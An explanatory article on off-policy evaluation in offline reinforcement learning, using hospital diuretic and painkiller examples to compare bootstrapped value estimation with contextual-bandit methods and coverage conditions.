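# Bootstrapping in offline reinforcement learning and why off-policy error is harder to control than in bandits

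## Value prediction from logged data: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where early choices change the situations in which later ones arise. Most of its methods learn by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning, as defined by Levine, Kumar and colleagues in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), instead learns entirely from a dataset collected once, under whatever decision rule was then in use. One of its central tasks is to predict how much reward a new decision rule would earn in the long run, using only records of what happened under an old one. The usual methods train a predictor partly on its own prediction for the next step. This is called bootstrapping (unrelated to the resampling method in statistics), and it makes prediction error harder to control than in ordinary regression or in bandits,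 which are one-step decision problems.

### States, actions and policies in a hospital

Loop diuretics are drugs that make the body excrete more salt and water. Doctors give them to breathless patients with fluid in the lungs, but differ considerably on when to start and stop. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) modeled the records of 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan as sequences of daily decisions. The state is the patient's condition on a given day, which they sorted into 60 types. The action is to give a loop diuretic that day or to withhold it. The reward is zero until the stay ends or reaches eight days, and then +100 if the patient went home alive and −100 if the patient died. A transition is the passage from one day's state to the next. Transitions are partly random, so two patients of the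 same type on the same drug can be in different conditions the next day. The standard model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The clinicians' habits amount to a policy, called the behavior policy because it produced the records. The target policy, written π, is the one whose long-run reward we want to know. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates that reward from data collected under another policy. In the diuretic study, Lee and colleagues estimated that, in cases where the learned policy differed meaningfully from clinicians' practice, it would cut mortality from 3.8% to 2.2%. The 2.2% is an off-policy estimate because no patient was treated under the learned policy.

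Medicine relies heavily on value predictions from logged data because nobody can let a program experiment freely on patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning. Only three had run a prospective trial on people, and 45 used only historical data.

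A reward is multiplied by the discount γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, once for each step it is delayed. Lee and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward of +100 that arrives five days from now counts as about 95.1 today. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1 step at γ = 0.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The value function of the target policy, Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from starting in state s, taking action a, and following π from then on:

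Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The policy's overall value, J(π), is the average of Q^π over the starting states and the actions that π picks in them. Without discounting, a hospital policy under which 5.4% of patients die (the actual rate in the Michigan records) has J = 94.6 − 5.4 = 89.2.

Everything after the first reward in that sum is itself a value, one step later and multiplied by γ. Hence the Bellman equation:

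Q^π = r + γP^πQ^π

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and P^π is the map that takes a function of state and action to its expected value one step later under the target policy. With 60 states and two actions, P^π is a 120 × 120 table, and the row for a pair (s, a) lists the probability of every possible next pair (s′, a′). Each entry is the probability that the patient moves to s′, which depends on the course of the disease, times the probability that the target policy chooses a′ in s′. Changing the target policy therefore changes P^π even when the database stays the same. The product γP^π is the discounted transition operator.

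The right-hand side of the equation defines a backup, T^π f = r + γP^π f, for any prediction f. The difference f − T^π f is the Bellman error of f. Q^π is the only function whose Bellman error is zero at every state and action.

### Two ways to build a training target

Suppose a patient receives the drug on Monday, stays through Tuesday, and goes home alive on Wednesday, with rewards of 0, 0 and 100. One can wait for the outcome and train the prediction for Monday's state and action on the full observed return, 0.99² × 100 = 98.01.

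That number depends partly on what the clinicians chose to do on Tuesday, so it partly reflects their policy rather than the target policy. The classical correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each record's return by one factor per step. Each factor is the probability that the target policy gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability that the clinicians' policy gives to it. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show how badly this method can scale with the number of steps. If the clinicians tossed a coin every day to decide whether to give the drug, and the target policy always gives it, each factor is 2 or 0. An eight-day record then agrees with the target policy one time in 256, and has a weight of 256 when it does.

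Bootstrapping avoids the product. Its target uses Monday's reward and Tuesday's state, and fills in the rest from the current prediction f:

target = r + γf(s′, π)

where f(s′, π) is the average of f(s′, a′) over the actions that π would take in s′. Say the current prediction for Tuesday's state is 80 with the drug and 60 without, and the target policy gives the drug there with probability 0.75. Then f(s′, π) = 75 and the target is 74.25. The temporal-difference error is the target minus the present prediction, r + γf(s′, π) − f(s, a). If the prediction for Monday stands at 70, the error is 4.25 and training pushes the prediction up. For a target policy that always withholds the drug, the same record gives a target of 59.4 and an error of −10.6. What the clinicians did on Tuesday enters neither calculation, which is why the method needs only transition tuples (s, a, r, s′) and can do without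 whole trajectories. Theoretical work usually goes one step further and treats the tuples as independent draws, with (s, a) coming from a fixed data distribution μ^D.

The drawback is that 75 is a guess. In the hospital data, the reward is zero on every day but the last, so most targets are only discounted predictions, and any error in a prediction carries over into the training label.

For a given state and action, the average temporal-difference error is the Bellman error with its sign reversed. Jiang and Xie explain why choosing f to minimize the squared temporal-difference errors still goes wrong. The average squared temporal-difference error equals the average squared Bellman error plus the variance of r + γf(s′, π), which depends on f. Minimizing the sum therefore favors predictions that vary little from one possible next state to another, whether or not the true values do. Ordinary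 regression also has label noise, but that noise does not depend on the predictor.

### Fitted Q-evaluation and least-squares temporal difference learning

A table of values is enough for 120 state-action pairs, and each of the 60 patient types has thousands of daily records. But Lee and colleagues obtained those 60 types by compressing 243 numbers per patient per day. Even if each number could only be a yes or a no, there would be more than 10⁷³ possible states, and hardly any would occur twice in the records. Predictions for one state then have to use data from similar states. Function approximation does this by fixing a class F of candidate functions, such as those a given neural network can represent, and searching it for a good one. Most of the theory concerns linear classes, f(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ, where φ(s, a) is a list of d known features and θ is a list of d weights.

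Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) turns bootstrapping into a series of ordinary regressions. It starts from some f₀, say zero everywhere, computes the label r + γf₀(s′, π) for each tuple, and fits a function f₁ to those labels by least squares. Then it recomputes the labels with f₁ and fits again. In round k, fₖ is the f in F that minimizes the average of

(f(s, a) − r − γfₖ₋₁(s′, π))²

The labels stay frozen during each fit, which sidesteps the variance problem above. Starting from zero, the first round predicts one step of reward, the second two steps, and so on. With a full table and unlimited data, every round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ; at γ = 0.99 it can take about 69 rounds to halve it. (Some papers call the algorithm fitted Q-iteration, a name that others keep for a relative that searches for the best policy.)

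Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) applies to linear classes and skips the iteration. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, write it in terms of a few averages over the data distribution:

- Σ, the average of φ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ, is the feature covariance (without subtraction of means).
- Σ_cr, the average of φ(s, a)φ(s′, a′)ᵀ with a′ drawn from the target policy, is the covariance between current and next features.
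- b is the average of φ(s, a)r.

One round of linear FQE solves Σθₖ = b + γΣ_crθₖ₋₁. LSTD requires the same θ on both sides, which gives

Aθ = b, with A = Σ − γΣ_cr

Equivalently, it picks the weights that make the average product of the temporal-difference error and each feature zero. If the true value function is linear in the features, its weights satisfy this condition, because under Q^π the temporal-difference error averages to zero at each state-action pair. They are the only solution when A is invertible. In practice, one estimates A and b by their sample averages.

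Σ depends only on the data, while Σ_cr also depends on the target policy. In *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) work out the tabular case, with one indicator feature for each state-action pair. There Σ⁻¹Σ_cr is P^π, so A = Σ(I − γP^π) and LSTD solves the Bellman equation itself. With fewer features than pairs, Σ⁻¹Σ_cr is a smaller d-by-d substitute for P^π, and its rows, unlike those of P^π, are not guaranteed to be probabilities that sum to one.

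### Assumptions about the function class and the data

Guarantees for either algorithm need one assumption about what F can express and another about what the data contains. A two-state example from Perdomo and colleagues is small enough that both can be checked by hand. The first state always leads to the second, the second always leads to itself, and there are no actions to choose. Each reward is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The only feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so every function in F has the form (θ, 2θ).

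Realizability is the assumption that Q^π lies in F. It holds here because the expected reward is always zero, so the true value is zero in both states, and θ = 0 represents that value.

Bellman completeness is a stronger condition than realizability, requiring T^π f to lie in F for every f in F. In the example, both states lead to the second state, where f is 2θ, so the backup of (θ, 2θ) is (2γθ, 2γθ). F contains only functions that double from the first state to the second, so the backup lies outside F unless θ or γ is zero. This affects FQE directly, because its labels in each round are noisy samples of a backup, but the regression can only return a function in F. Completeness combined with suitable coverage gives guarantees that realizability alone does not.

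Completeness is also hard to ensure. Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that adding functions to a class never destroys realizability but can destroy completeness. In the two-state example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, the larger class of all (θ, 2θ) is not, and the still larger class of all functions on two states is complete again. An analyst who suspects that a model is too simple therefore cannot assume that a richer one is safer.

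Feature coverage requires the data to span every direction of feature space, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ stays above some positive constant. Suppose two of the features are "high reading on a heart-failure test" and "received the drug", and clinicians gave the drug to exactly the patients with high readings. The two features then always agree in the records, so no regression can separate their effects, and the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

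Concentrability compares visits to states and actions rather than directions. The discounted occupancy μ^π is the distribution of states and actions that the target policy visits, with step t weighted by (1−γ)γ^t, and μ^D is the distribution of states and actions in the logged data. Concentrability bounds the largest ratio μ^π(s, a)/μ^D(s, a). If the target policy spends 10% of its discounted time withholding the drug from one type of patient, and that combination makes up 0.1% of the records, the ratio is 100. If it never occurs in the records, the ratio is infinite. Che states the condition for all policies, which a search for the best policy may require, but evaluating a single target policy requires the bound only for that policy.

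Neither coverage condition implies the other. If every record in the two-state example comes from the first state, the single feature direction is fully covered (Σ = 1), but concentrability is infinite because the process moves to the second state after one step and stays there. If the records are split evenly between the states, concentrability falls below 2 for a process that starts in the first state. Conversely, listing the same feature twice makes Σ singular but does not change concentrability.

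### Contextual bandits and lower bounds

A contextual bandit is a decision problem that ends after one step, which Jiang and Xie describe as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one. A context arrives, the decision-maker picks an action and receives a reward, and the choice does not affect the next context. An emergency doctor who picks one painkiller per patient and notes the relief an hour later faces roughly this problem. Importance sampling weights are much smaller here, since a coin-tossing behavior policy produces weights of at most 2, whereas eight days of coin tosses produced 256. There is no next state to predict, so the γP^π term disappears, leaving ordinary regression on rewards. Setting γ = 0 in a longer problem has the same effect.

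Many of the results on why longer problems are harder are lower bounds. In Che's account, a lower bound is a theorem that, under a given set of assumptions, every algorithm with fewer than a given number of samples fails on at least one problem that satisfies those assumptions.

A common way to prove a lower bound is to build two problems that are hard to distinguish from the data. For example, in a bandit with a single context, clinicians might use a rare drug once in 1,000 cases. The drug's reward is 0 in one version of the problem and 1 in the other, and everything else is identical. A sample of 100 records misses the drug entirely with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. When that happens, the two versions produce the same data, so any algorithm gives the same answer to both and is wrong by at least a half in one of them. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes about 3,000 records.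 This bound is unsurprising, because the policy that always gives the drug has a concentrability of 1,000.

Theorists call a class of problems tractable when the number of samples needed grows no faster than a polynomial in quantities such as the number of features, the horizon and the inverse of the tolerated error. An exponential lower bound means that no algorithm can achieve this across the whole class. Some datasets of that kind may still be usable, because the bound only shows that the class contains some hard problems, and a stronger assumption may exclude them. Che describes research in the area as a back-and-forth in which a counterexample prompts a stronger assumption, and once an algorithm succeeds under it, theorists weaken the assumption until they find another counterexample.

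## Discount zero: predicting immediate reward in a contextual bandit

When γ = 0, the Bellman equation reduces to Q^π = r, so an action's value is its expected immediate reward. In the hospital example, Monday's training target was 74.25, all of it a discounted prediction about Tuesday. With γ = 0, the target is the reward observed on Monday, which is 0.

The methods of the previous section then become the same method. The labels in FQE no longer contain the previous prediction, so every round repeats the first regression. In LSTD, A = Σ − γΣ_cr becomes Σ, and the equation Aθ = b becomes

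Σθ = b

which is the standard equation for linear least squares. Minimizing the squared temporal-difference errors is also sound now, because the only noise left in the target is reward noise.

When γ is zero, the training step depends on neither Σ_cr nor the target policy π. The same fitted weights therefore work for every target policy, and the analyst uses π only afterward, to average the predictions over the actions π would choose. When γ is above zero, each policy needs its own fit.

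Setting γ to zero also limits the prediction to immediate reward. In the diuretic records, the model would predict only the same day's reward, not whether a drug given on Monday saves a life on Thursday. Setting γ to zero is useful for problems that end after one step, and for separating the difficulties that bootstrapping adds from those that exist without it.

### Why realizability and completeness coincide

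At γ = 0, the backup T^π f equals r for every function f, and Q^π also equals r. Bellman completeness and realizability therefore both require only that the class F contain r.

With a discount of zero, every backup in the two-state example of Perdomo and colleagues is (0, 0), which is in the class. Enlarging a class that contains r also no longer risks breaking completeness, though the larger class may need more data, as in any regression.

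### The regression error bound

Amortila and colleagues begin their analysis of LSTD with this case. Let φ₀ be the average feature vector over the starting contexts and the actions that the target policy picks in them. If the reward is linear in the features with true weights θ*, the policy's value is φ₀ᵀθ*, and the error of the estimate is φ₀ᵀ(θ̂ − θ*), where θ̂ holds the fitted weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the size of this error is at most a constant times

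‖φ₀‖_Σ⁻¹ · √(log(1/δ)/n) · V_max

where ‖φ₀‖_Σ⁻¹ stands for √(φ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹φ₀). (Strictly, Σ here is the sample average; the version with the true Σ needs some further regularity conditions.)

V_max is the largest possible value, which at γ = 0 is the largest possible single reward. The error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records halve it. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the bound by only about 1.5.

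The norm of φ₀ measures coverage. Suppose each drug has its own indicator feature and the target policy always gives a drug that appears in a share p of the records. The norm is then 1/√p, and the error scales as 1/√(pn), where pn is the number of records with that drug. The norm is 1.4 for a drug in half the records and 32 for a drug in one of every 1,000.

If feature coverage holds and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the norm is at most the Euclidean length of φ₀ divided by √λ. Feature coverage is a stronger condition than evaluating a single policy requires, since a rarely used drug doesn't worsen the estimate for a policy that never prescribes it.

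The proof rewrites the regression estimate as a weighted average of the observed rewards, where record i has weight wᵢ = φ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(sᵢ, aᵢ). Under realizability, the weighted average of the expected rewards is exactly φ₀ᵀθ*, so the error is the average of wᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is the reward noise in record i. The average of wᵢ² is the square of ‖φ₀‖_Σ⁻¹, so if the noise has standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ‖φ₀‖_Σ⁻¹/√n. This step relies on γ = 0, because otherwise the weights would also depend on the random next states in the data.

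### Estimating the reward of an untried action

Suppose an emergency department has records of 10,000 patients treated for pain, 1,000 for each of ten painkillers given at a standard dose. The noise in their relief scores has a standard deviation of 1. Feature i is the dose of drug i in units of the standard dose, so the ten feature vectors in the data are orthonormal and Σ is the identity matrix divided by 10.

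The target policy gives everyone a new pill with 0.6 of a dose of the first drug and 0.8 of a dose of the second. Nobody in the data ever took it. Its feature vector has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and φ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹φ₀ is 10. The standard error of its predicted relief is

√(d/n) = √(10/10,000) ≈ 0.03

A direct calculation gives the same number. The average relief for each drug has a variance of 1/1,000, so the prediction, 0.6 times the first average plus 0.8 times the second, has a variance of (0.36 + 0.64)/1,000 = 1/1,000. In the proof's terms, records of the first drug get a weight of 6, records of the second get 8, and the rest get zero. Any other unit-length mixture of the ten drugs has the same standard error if it is fixed in advance.

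Concentrability is infinite here, since the target policy always takes an action that never occurs in the data. Realizability and feature coverage are enough anyway. (With longer horizons they are not, and an unseen mixture of this kind is an ingredient of the chain of states described in a later section.)

The bound has no separate factor for the number of features, unlike the versions used in online reinforcement learning, which have d + log(1/δ) in place of log(1/δ). Amortila and colleagues explain that the larger bounds hold for all possible φ₀ at once, whereas evaluating one policy involves a single φ₀. In the painkiller example, the distance between the ten estimated weights and the true ones is about √(10 × 0.001) = 0.1. The resulting error for a mixture fixed in advance is only about 0.03, but it could be nearly 0.1 if an analyst searches the fitted model for the most promising mixture.

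The data must also be non-adaptive. If doctors favored whichever drug had done well so far, the weights would depend on earlier reward noise and the proof would fail.

### Importance weighting in one step

Regression needs a model of the reward, and importance weighting (another name for importance sampling) does not. With one step, its product of factors shrinks to a single ratio,

ρ = π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)

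where π_b is the behavior policy. The estimate is the average of ρ times the observed reward. As Agarwal and Kakade (2019) show in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, a set of lecture notes, the estimate is unbiased whenever the behavior policy gives some probability to every action that the target policy might take. The behavior policy takes action a with probability π_b(a|s), the weight divides by the same number, and what remains is the target policy's probability.

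Its variance is

(1/n) · (E[ρ²σ²] + Var[ρr])

with σ² the variance of the reward noise for a given context and action, and r the expected reward. The first term is reward noise, magnified by the square of the weight. The second comes from the random choice of contexts and actions, and it can be large even when rewards have no noise at all. Say clinicians toss a coin between two painkillers that both always give a relief of exactly 1, and the target policy always picks the first. Each weighted reward is then 2 or 0. The estimate from 100 records has a standard error of 0.1, although a single record of the first drug would give a regression the exact answer.

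The error can stay small even when a few weights are large. Suppose the two policies make the same fixed choice for 99% of patients, and for the other 1% the target policy picks a drug that clinicians choose one time in 100. The largest weight is 100, but the average squared weight is only about 2. With 10,000 records and rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest weight, bounds the error at 1.36 with 95% confidence. That is useless for a value between 0 and 1. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, gives a bound of about 0.06.

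The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches by adding the importance-weighted average of a reward model's residuals to the model's prediction. In the coin-toss example, a model that predicts 0.9 instead of 1 leaves residuals of 0.1, and the standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.01 without any bias. A reward model can help even when the target policy is the behavior policy and every weight is 1, as Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*. The plain average of the observed rewards is then not the best estimate of the policy's value, because it still varies with which actions happened to be sampled.

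### Missing coverage and wrong reward models

Some problems remain at γ = 0 and also affect problems with longer horizons. The simplest is missing data. Suppose the target policy gives a new drug to 10% of patients, and the records contain nothing informative about that drug. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's value is uncertain by 0.1, however many records there are. More generally, Agarwal and Kakade show that when the target policy and the policy that produced the data systematically disagree on a fraction ε of contexts, a bias proportional to ε is unavoidable without further assumptions.

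*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) lists several recent remedies, including extrapolating rewards and restricting the set of actions or policies. According to the paper, none of these can handle entirely new actions or a behavior policy that always makes the same choice in a given context. The linear painkiller model can handle a new action, the new pill, only by assuming that known features fully determine its expected reward.

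Large action sets cause problems even when every action has some chance of appearing, because the importance weights grow as the behavior policy spreads its probability over more actions. One response is to represent actions by features, or embeddings, so that similar actions share data. *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Chandak, Liu and Lee, 2025) learns such embeddings from the logged data by minimizing the estimator's mean squared error, and reports lower errors than the baselines on one synthetic and one real dataset.

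Any method that uses data on some actions to predict the reward of others can be biased if it assumes the wrong relationship between them. Suppose the first two painkillers interfere with each other, and the combined pill gives 0.5 less relief than the linear model predicts. All 10,000 records are of single drugs, so the model fits them perfectly and the reported standard error is still 0.03. The actual error is about 0.5, and more records of single drugs will not reduce it. Importance weighting avoids this kind of bias, but it cannot estimate the relief from a pill that nobody took.

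How much does it cost to assume nothing about the reward function? Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, answered with a minimax bound, which is a limit on how well the best possible estimator can do on the worst problem in a class. They fixed both policies and the distribution of contexts, and let the reward function be anything with a mean between 0 and R_max and a noise variance of at most σ². When contexts vary continuously, so that no two records share one, and n is large enough, every estimator has a mean squared error on some problem of at least

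(E[ρ²σ²] + E[ρ²R_max²]) / (700n)

The first term comes from reward noise, and the second remains even if rewards are deterministic. To prove this, Wang and colleagues let the expected reward of each context and action be either 0 or R_max, drawn at random. Since no context comes up twice, one patient's outcome doesn't help predict the next patient's, and a fixed reward function is as hard to average over as pure noise. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator both match the bound up to a constant factor, so in this setting no method can improve on their worst-case error by more than that factor.

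If contexts recur often enough to average the rewards for each one, the second term disappears and importance weighting is no longer optimal. A correct linear model has a similar effect, so the painkiller estimate does not contradict the bound.

The bound is a real limit, but it is milder than the lower bounds for longer problems. It falls as 1/n, and its size depends on the average squared weight, which is 2 when the behavior policy chooses between two drugs by coin toss and the target policy always picks the same one. A bandit with moderate weights therefore never needs an exponential amount of data, even when nothing is known about its rewards.

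Reward models are rarely either perfect or worthless, so Wang and colleagues also proposed SWITCH, which uses importance weighting (or the doubly robust estimator) for actions whose importance weights fall at or below a threshold and the reward model for the rest. They choose the threshold that minimizes the estimated variance plus a cautious upper bound on the squared bias. In tests on ten classification datasets converted into bandit problems, the doubly robust version of SWITCH did better overall than the standard estimators, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

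### Errors from overparameterized models

The two approaches also differ when used to choose a policy. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compares them using models flexible enough to fit every training record exactly, as large neural networks can. The first approach fits a regression to rewards and picks the action with the highest prediction, while the second directly trains a policy to maximize its importance-weighted value. The paper measures bandit error, which is the value lost because the data show only the reward of the action taken.

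The paper's simplest example has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 2 in every context, and a behavior policy that chooses between them with equal probability. Because all rewards are positive, a flexible policy gets the highest importance-weighted score by memorizing the random choices, puting all its probability on the action in each record. For a new context, a nearest-neighbor policy copies the action from the closest record and picks the worse action half the time. Its average reward is 0.5 below the best policy's, and more data does not help. Regression with the same nearest-neighbor rule correctly predicts a reward of 2 for the second action, so the resulting policy always chooses it.

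This problem arises because the best fit to a record depends on which action the behavior policy happened to take. It is separate from the variance of the weights, which are never more than 2 here. Regression avoids it because the true rewards are the best predictions whichever action appears. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that if the behavior policy takes every action with probability at least τ, the value lost by the regression approach is at most 2/√τ times the root mean squared error of its reward predictions. If the behavior policy chooses by coin toss and that error is 0.03, the loss is at most 0.085.

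Their experiments with neural networks are consistent with this. On 50 synthetic datasets with two actions and 100 training records each, reward regression had almost no bandit error, while importance-weighted policy training had a lot. They then turned CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten possible labels, into a bandit problem with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. Adding 0.1 to every reward doesn't change the best policy, but it makes all rewards positive, and policy training then had the largest bandit error of the methods compared. Subtracting 0.1 left only the rewards for correct labels positive, which removed much of the problem. This fix requires a constant that separates the best action's reward from all the others, and few problems outside classification have one.

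The image results come from one run per setting, and the proof that policy training fails on new contexts covers nearest-neighbor models, not neural networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues caution that the ranking may reverse when the model class is small and wrong, or when the behavior policy never takes some actions. They expect the problem to carry over to longer horizons.

### Language-model training as a bandit problem

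Offline preference training of language models often has this one-step form. Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization train a model on a fixed set of response pairs, with the better response in each pair labeled. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as staying within the contextual bandit setting, where the prompt is the context and the whole response is a single action. One can also treat each token, or word fragment, as an action and the text so far as the state, but the preference labels apply only to complete responses.

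Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that implementations of such systems typically set the discount to γ = 1, rather than zero, across the tokens of a response, so that all the tokens count as one action. The problem has one step because the response does not determine the next prompt. When the response does determine the next prompt, as in a conversation of several turns, one can model the exchange as a problem with a longer horizon.

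## Discount above zero: how error follows the target policy

With a positive discount, an action's value includes the rewards that come after it, so a wrong prediction about one state also distorts the predictions for the states that lead there. The amount of distortion depends on how often the target policy reaches the state with the wrong prediction.

### From Bellman error to value error

Let ε = f − T^π f be the Bellman error of a prediction f. Written out,

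ε = f − r − γP^π f

For the true value function the same expression is zero, so Q^π − r − γP^πQ^π = 0. Subtracting this from the line above cancels the reward:

ε = (I − γP^π)(f − Q^π)

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets has an inverse whenever γ < 1, which gives

f − Q^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ε

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, expand this inverse as the series I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, and therefore

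f − Q^π = ε + γP^πε + γ²(P^π)²ε + …

Applying P^π t times averages a function over the states and actions that the target policy reaches t steps later. So the error in Monday's prediction is Monday's Bellman error, plus γ times the expected Bellman error on Tuesday, plus γ² times the expected error on Wednesday, and so on along the path a patient would take under the target policy. At γ = 0, only Monday's term remains.

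Chen and colleagues also show that the inverse has no negative entries and that each row sums to 1/(1−γ). If the Bellman error is at most 0.1 everywhere, the value error is therefore at most 1 at γ = 0.9 and at most 10 at γ = 0.99. Regression seldom guarantees a small Bellman error everywhere, because it controls the average squared error over the records and can leave a large error in a rare state.

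The policy's estimated value, J_f(π), is the average of f over the starting states and the actions that π picks in them. Averaging the series in the same way gives step t a weight of γ^t. The discounted occupancy μ^π has the same weights times 1−γ, so

J_f(π) − J(π) = E_{μ^π}[ε] / (1−γ)

Jiang and Xie point out that this is an exact equality with no squares or absolute values, so positive and negative Bellman errors can cancel. The difficulty is that the average is over the target policy's states and actions, while the data come from μ^D.

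Reweighting connects the two. The average of ε under μ^π equals the average of (μ^π/μ^D)ε under μ^D, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ √C · √(E_{μ^D}[ε²]) / (1−γ), with C = Σ μ^π(s, a)²/μ^D(s, a)

The sum runs over all state-action pairs. This coverage coefficient C equals 1 when the target policy visits states and actions in the same proportions as the data, and it never exceeds the largest ratio μ^π/μ^D, which concentrability bounds.

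### One log, two target policies

A log with three kinds of record shows how much the discount matters. Every process starts in state s₀, which has two actions. "Stay" leads back to s₀, and "go" leads to s₁, which has a single action and loops forever. Of the records, 49.5% show "stay" in s₀, 49.5% show "go" in s₀, and 1% start in s₁. (Shares like these can arise when most records stop after one step.)

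At γ = 0, the policy "always stay" has all its occupancy on (s₀, stay), and "always go" has all of it on (s₀, go). The coverage coefficient is 1/0.495 = 2.02 for both. At γ = 0.9, nothing changes for "always stay", because it never leaves s₀. "Always go" now spends 10% of its discounted time on its first action and 90% in s₁, so its coefficient is

0.1²/0.495 + 0.9²/0.01 = 81.02

The log hasn't changed, and neither policy does anything that the records lack.

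Suppose all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero, but a fitted function gives s₁ a value of 1. The backup of that value is 0.9, which leaves a Bellman error of 0.1 at s₁. The function gives (s₀, go) a value of 0.9. This is wrong by 0.9, but it agrees perfectly with the backup from s₁, so the Bellman error there is zero. Suppose the Bellman error at (s₀, stay) is zero as well. The root mean square Bellman error over the log is then √(0.01 × 0.1²) = 0.01, and 99% of the records show no error at all. Yet the estimated value of "always go" is off by

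0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is √81.02 × 0.01/0.1 ≈ 0.90, which is nearly tight in this case. For "always stay", the bound is 0.14 and the actual error is zero.

With the Bellman error at s₁ held at 0.1, other discounts give the following results for "always go":

| Discount γ | Effective horizon | Coverage coefficient | Error in the policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.02 | 0 |
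| 0.5 | 2 | 25.51 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 81.02 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 98.01 | 9.9 |

The coefficient levels off just below 100 because s₁ makes up one record in a hundred. After that, the error grows because of the factor 1/(1−γ). Part of that growth reflects scale, since the largest possible value grows by the same factor.

Nor can a cleverer estimator avoid the problem. In *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022), the efficiency bound is the smallest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator can reach as the sample grows. For n independent records and a known distribution of starting states, it is

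E_{μ^D}[(μ^π/μ^D)² · Var(r + γQ^π(s′, π))] / ((1−γ)²n)

with the variance taken for a given state and action. If rewards in the stay-or-go log have noise with a standard deviation of 1, that variance is 1 everywhere, because the transitions are certain. The smallest possible standard error is then √(C/n)/(1−γ). With 1,000 records at γ = 0.9, it comes to 0.45 for "always stay" and 2.85 for "always go". At γ = 0 it is 0.045 for both. Estimating "always go" as precisely as "always stay" takes 40 times as many records, because everything known about rewards in s₁ comes from about ten of the 1,000. Almost half the records do end in s₁, but those records contain no information about what happens afterward.

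At γ = 0, the formula reduces to the reward-noise term from the bandit problem. A positive discount adds noise from the transitions. In the diuretic data, where only the last day has a reward, all the noise in r + γQ^π(s′, π) on earlier days comes from uncertainty about the patient's condition the next day.

Coverage is harder to check than in a bandit. Uehara and colleagues note that knowing the behavior policy is enough to compute the importance weights in a bandit, but in reinforcement learning the ratio μ^π/μ^D remains unknown because it depends on the transitions. An analyst who knows exactly how the clinicians chose treatments still has to estimate which states patients would reach under the target policy, from data that may hardly cover those states.

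### Why squared temporal-difference error fails as a loss

If the Bellman error matters so much, an obvious plan is to minimize its average square over the log. But each record shows only one next state, so the log provides only the squared temporal-difference error, which includes the extra variance described earlier. For a fixed state and action, its average is

ε² + Var(r) + γ²Var(f(s′, π))

when the reward noise is independent of the next state. The last term, the one that depends on f, is zero only if γ = 0 or the next prediction is certain.

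A small example shows the size of the resulting bias. From state A, a process moves with equal chance to B or C, with no reward. B then gives a reward of 1, C gives 0, and the process ends. Half the records start in A and a quarter each in B and C. At γ = 0.9 the true values of A, B and C are 0.45, 1 and 0. A table with one entry per state can represent them exactly, and the data are unlimited. The average squared temporal-difference error of the true values is 0.101, all of it from the uncertain step out of A. Minimizing this loss gives B a value of 0.776 and C a value of 0.224, and lowers the loss to 0.056. Moving the values of B and C closer together makes the step out of A look more predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the errors on the two certain rewards add to it.

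Testing on fresh records would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong values would have the lower loss there too. Uehara and colleagues note that value estimation has no natural counterpart to cross-validation, the standard way to choose between models in supervised learning.

Jiang and Xie describe two repairs. In 1995, Baird proposed drawing two independent next states from the same state and action and multiplying their temporal-difference errors. Because the draws are independent, the average product equals the squared Bellman error. For the true value of A, each error is +0.45 or −0.45, and the four equally likely products average to zero. The need for two draws is called the double-sampling problem. A simulator can provide both draws, but a hospital cannot, because it observes only one next state each time it treats a patient.

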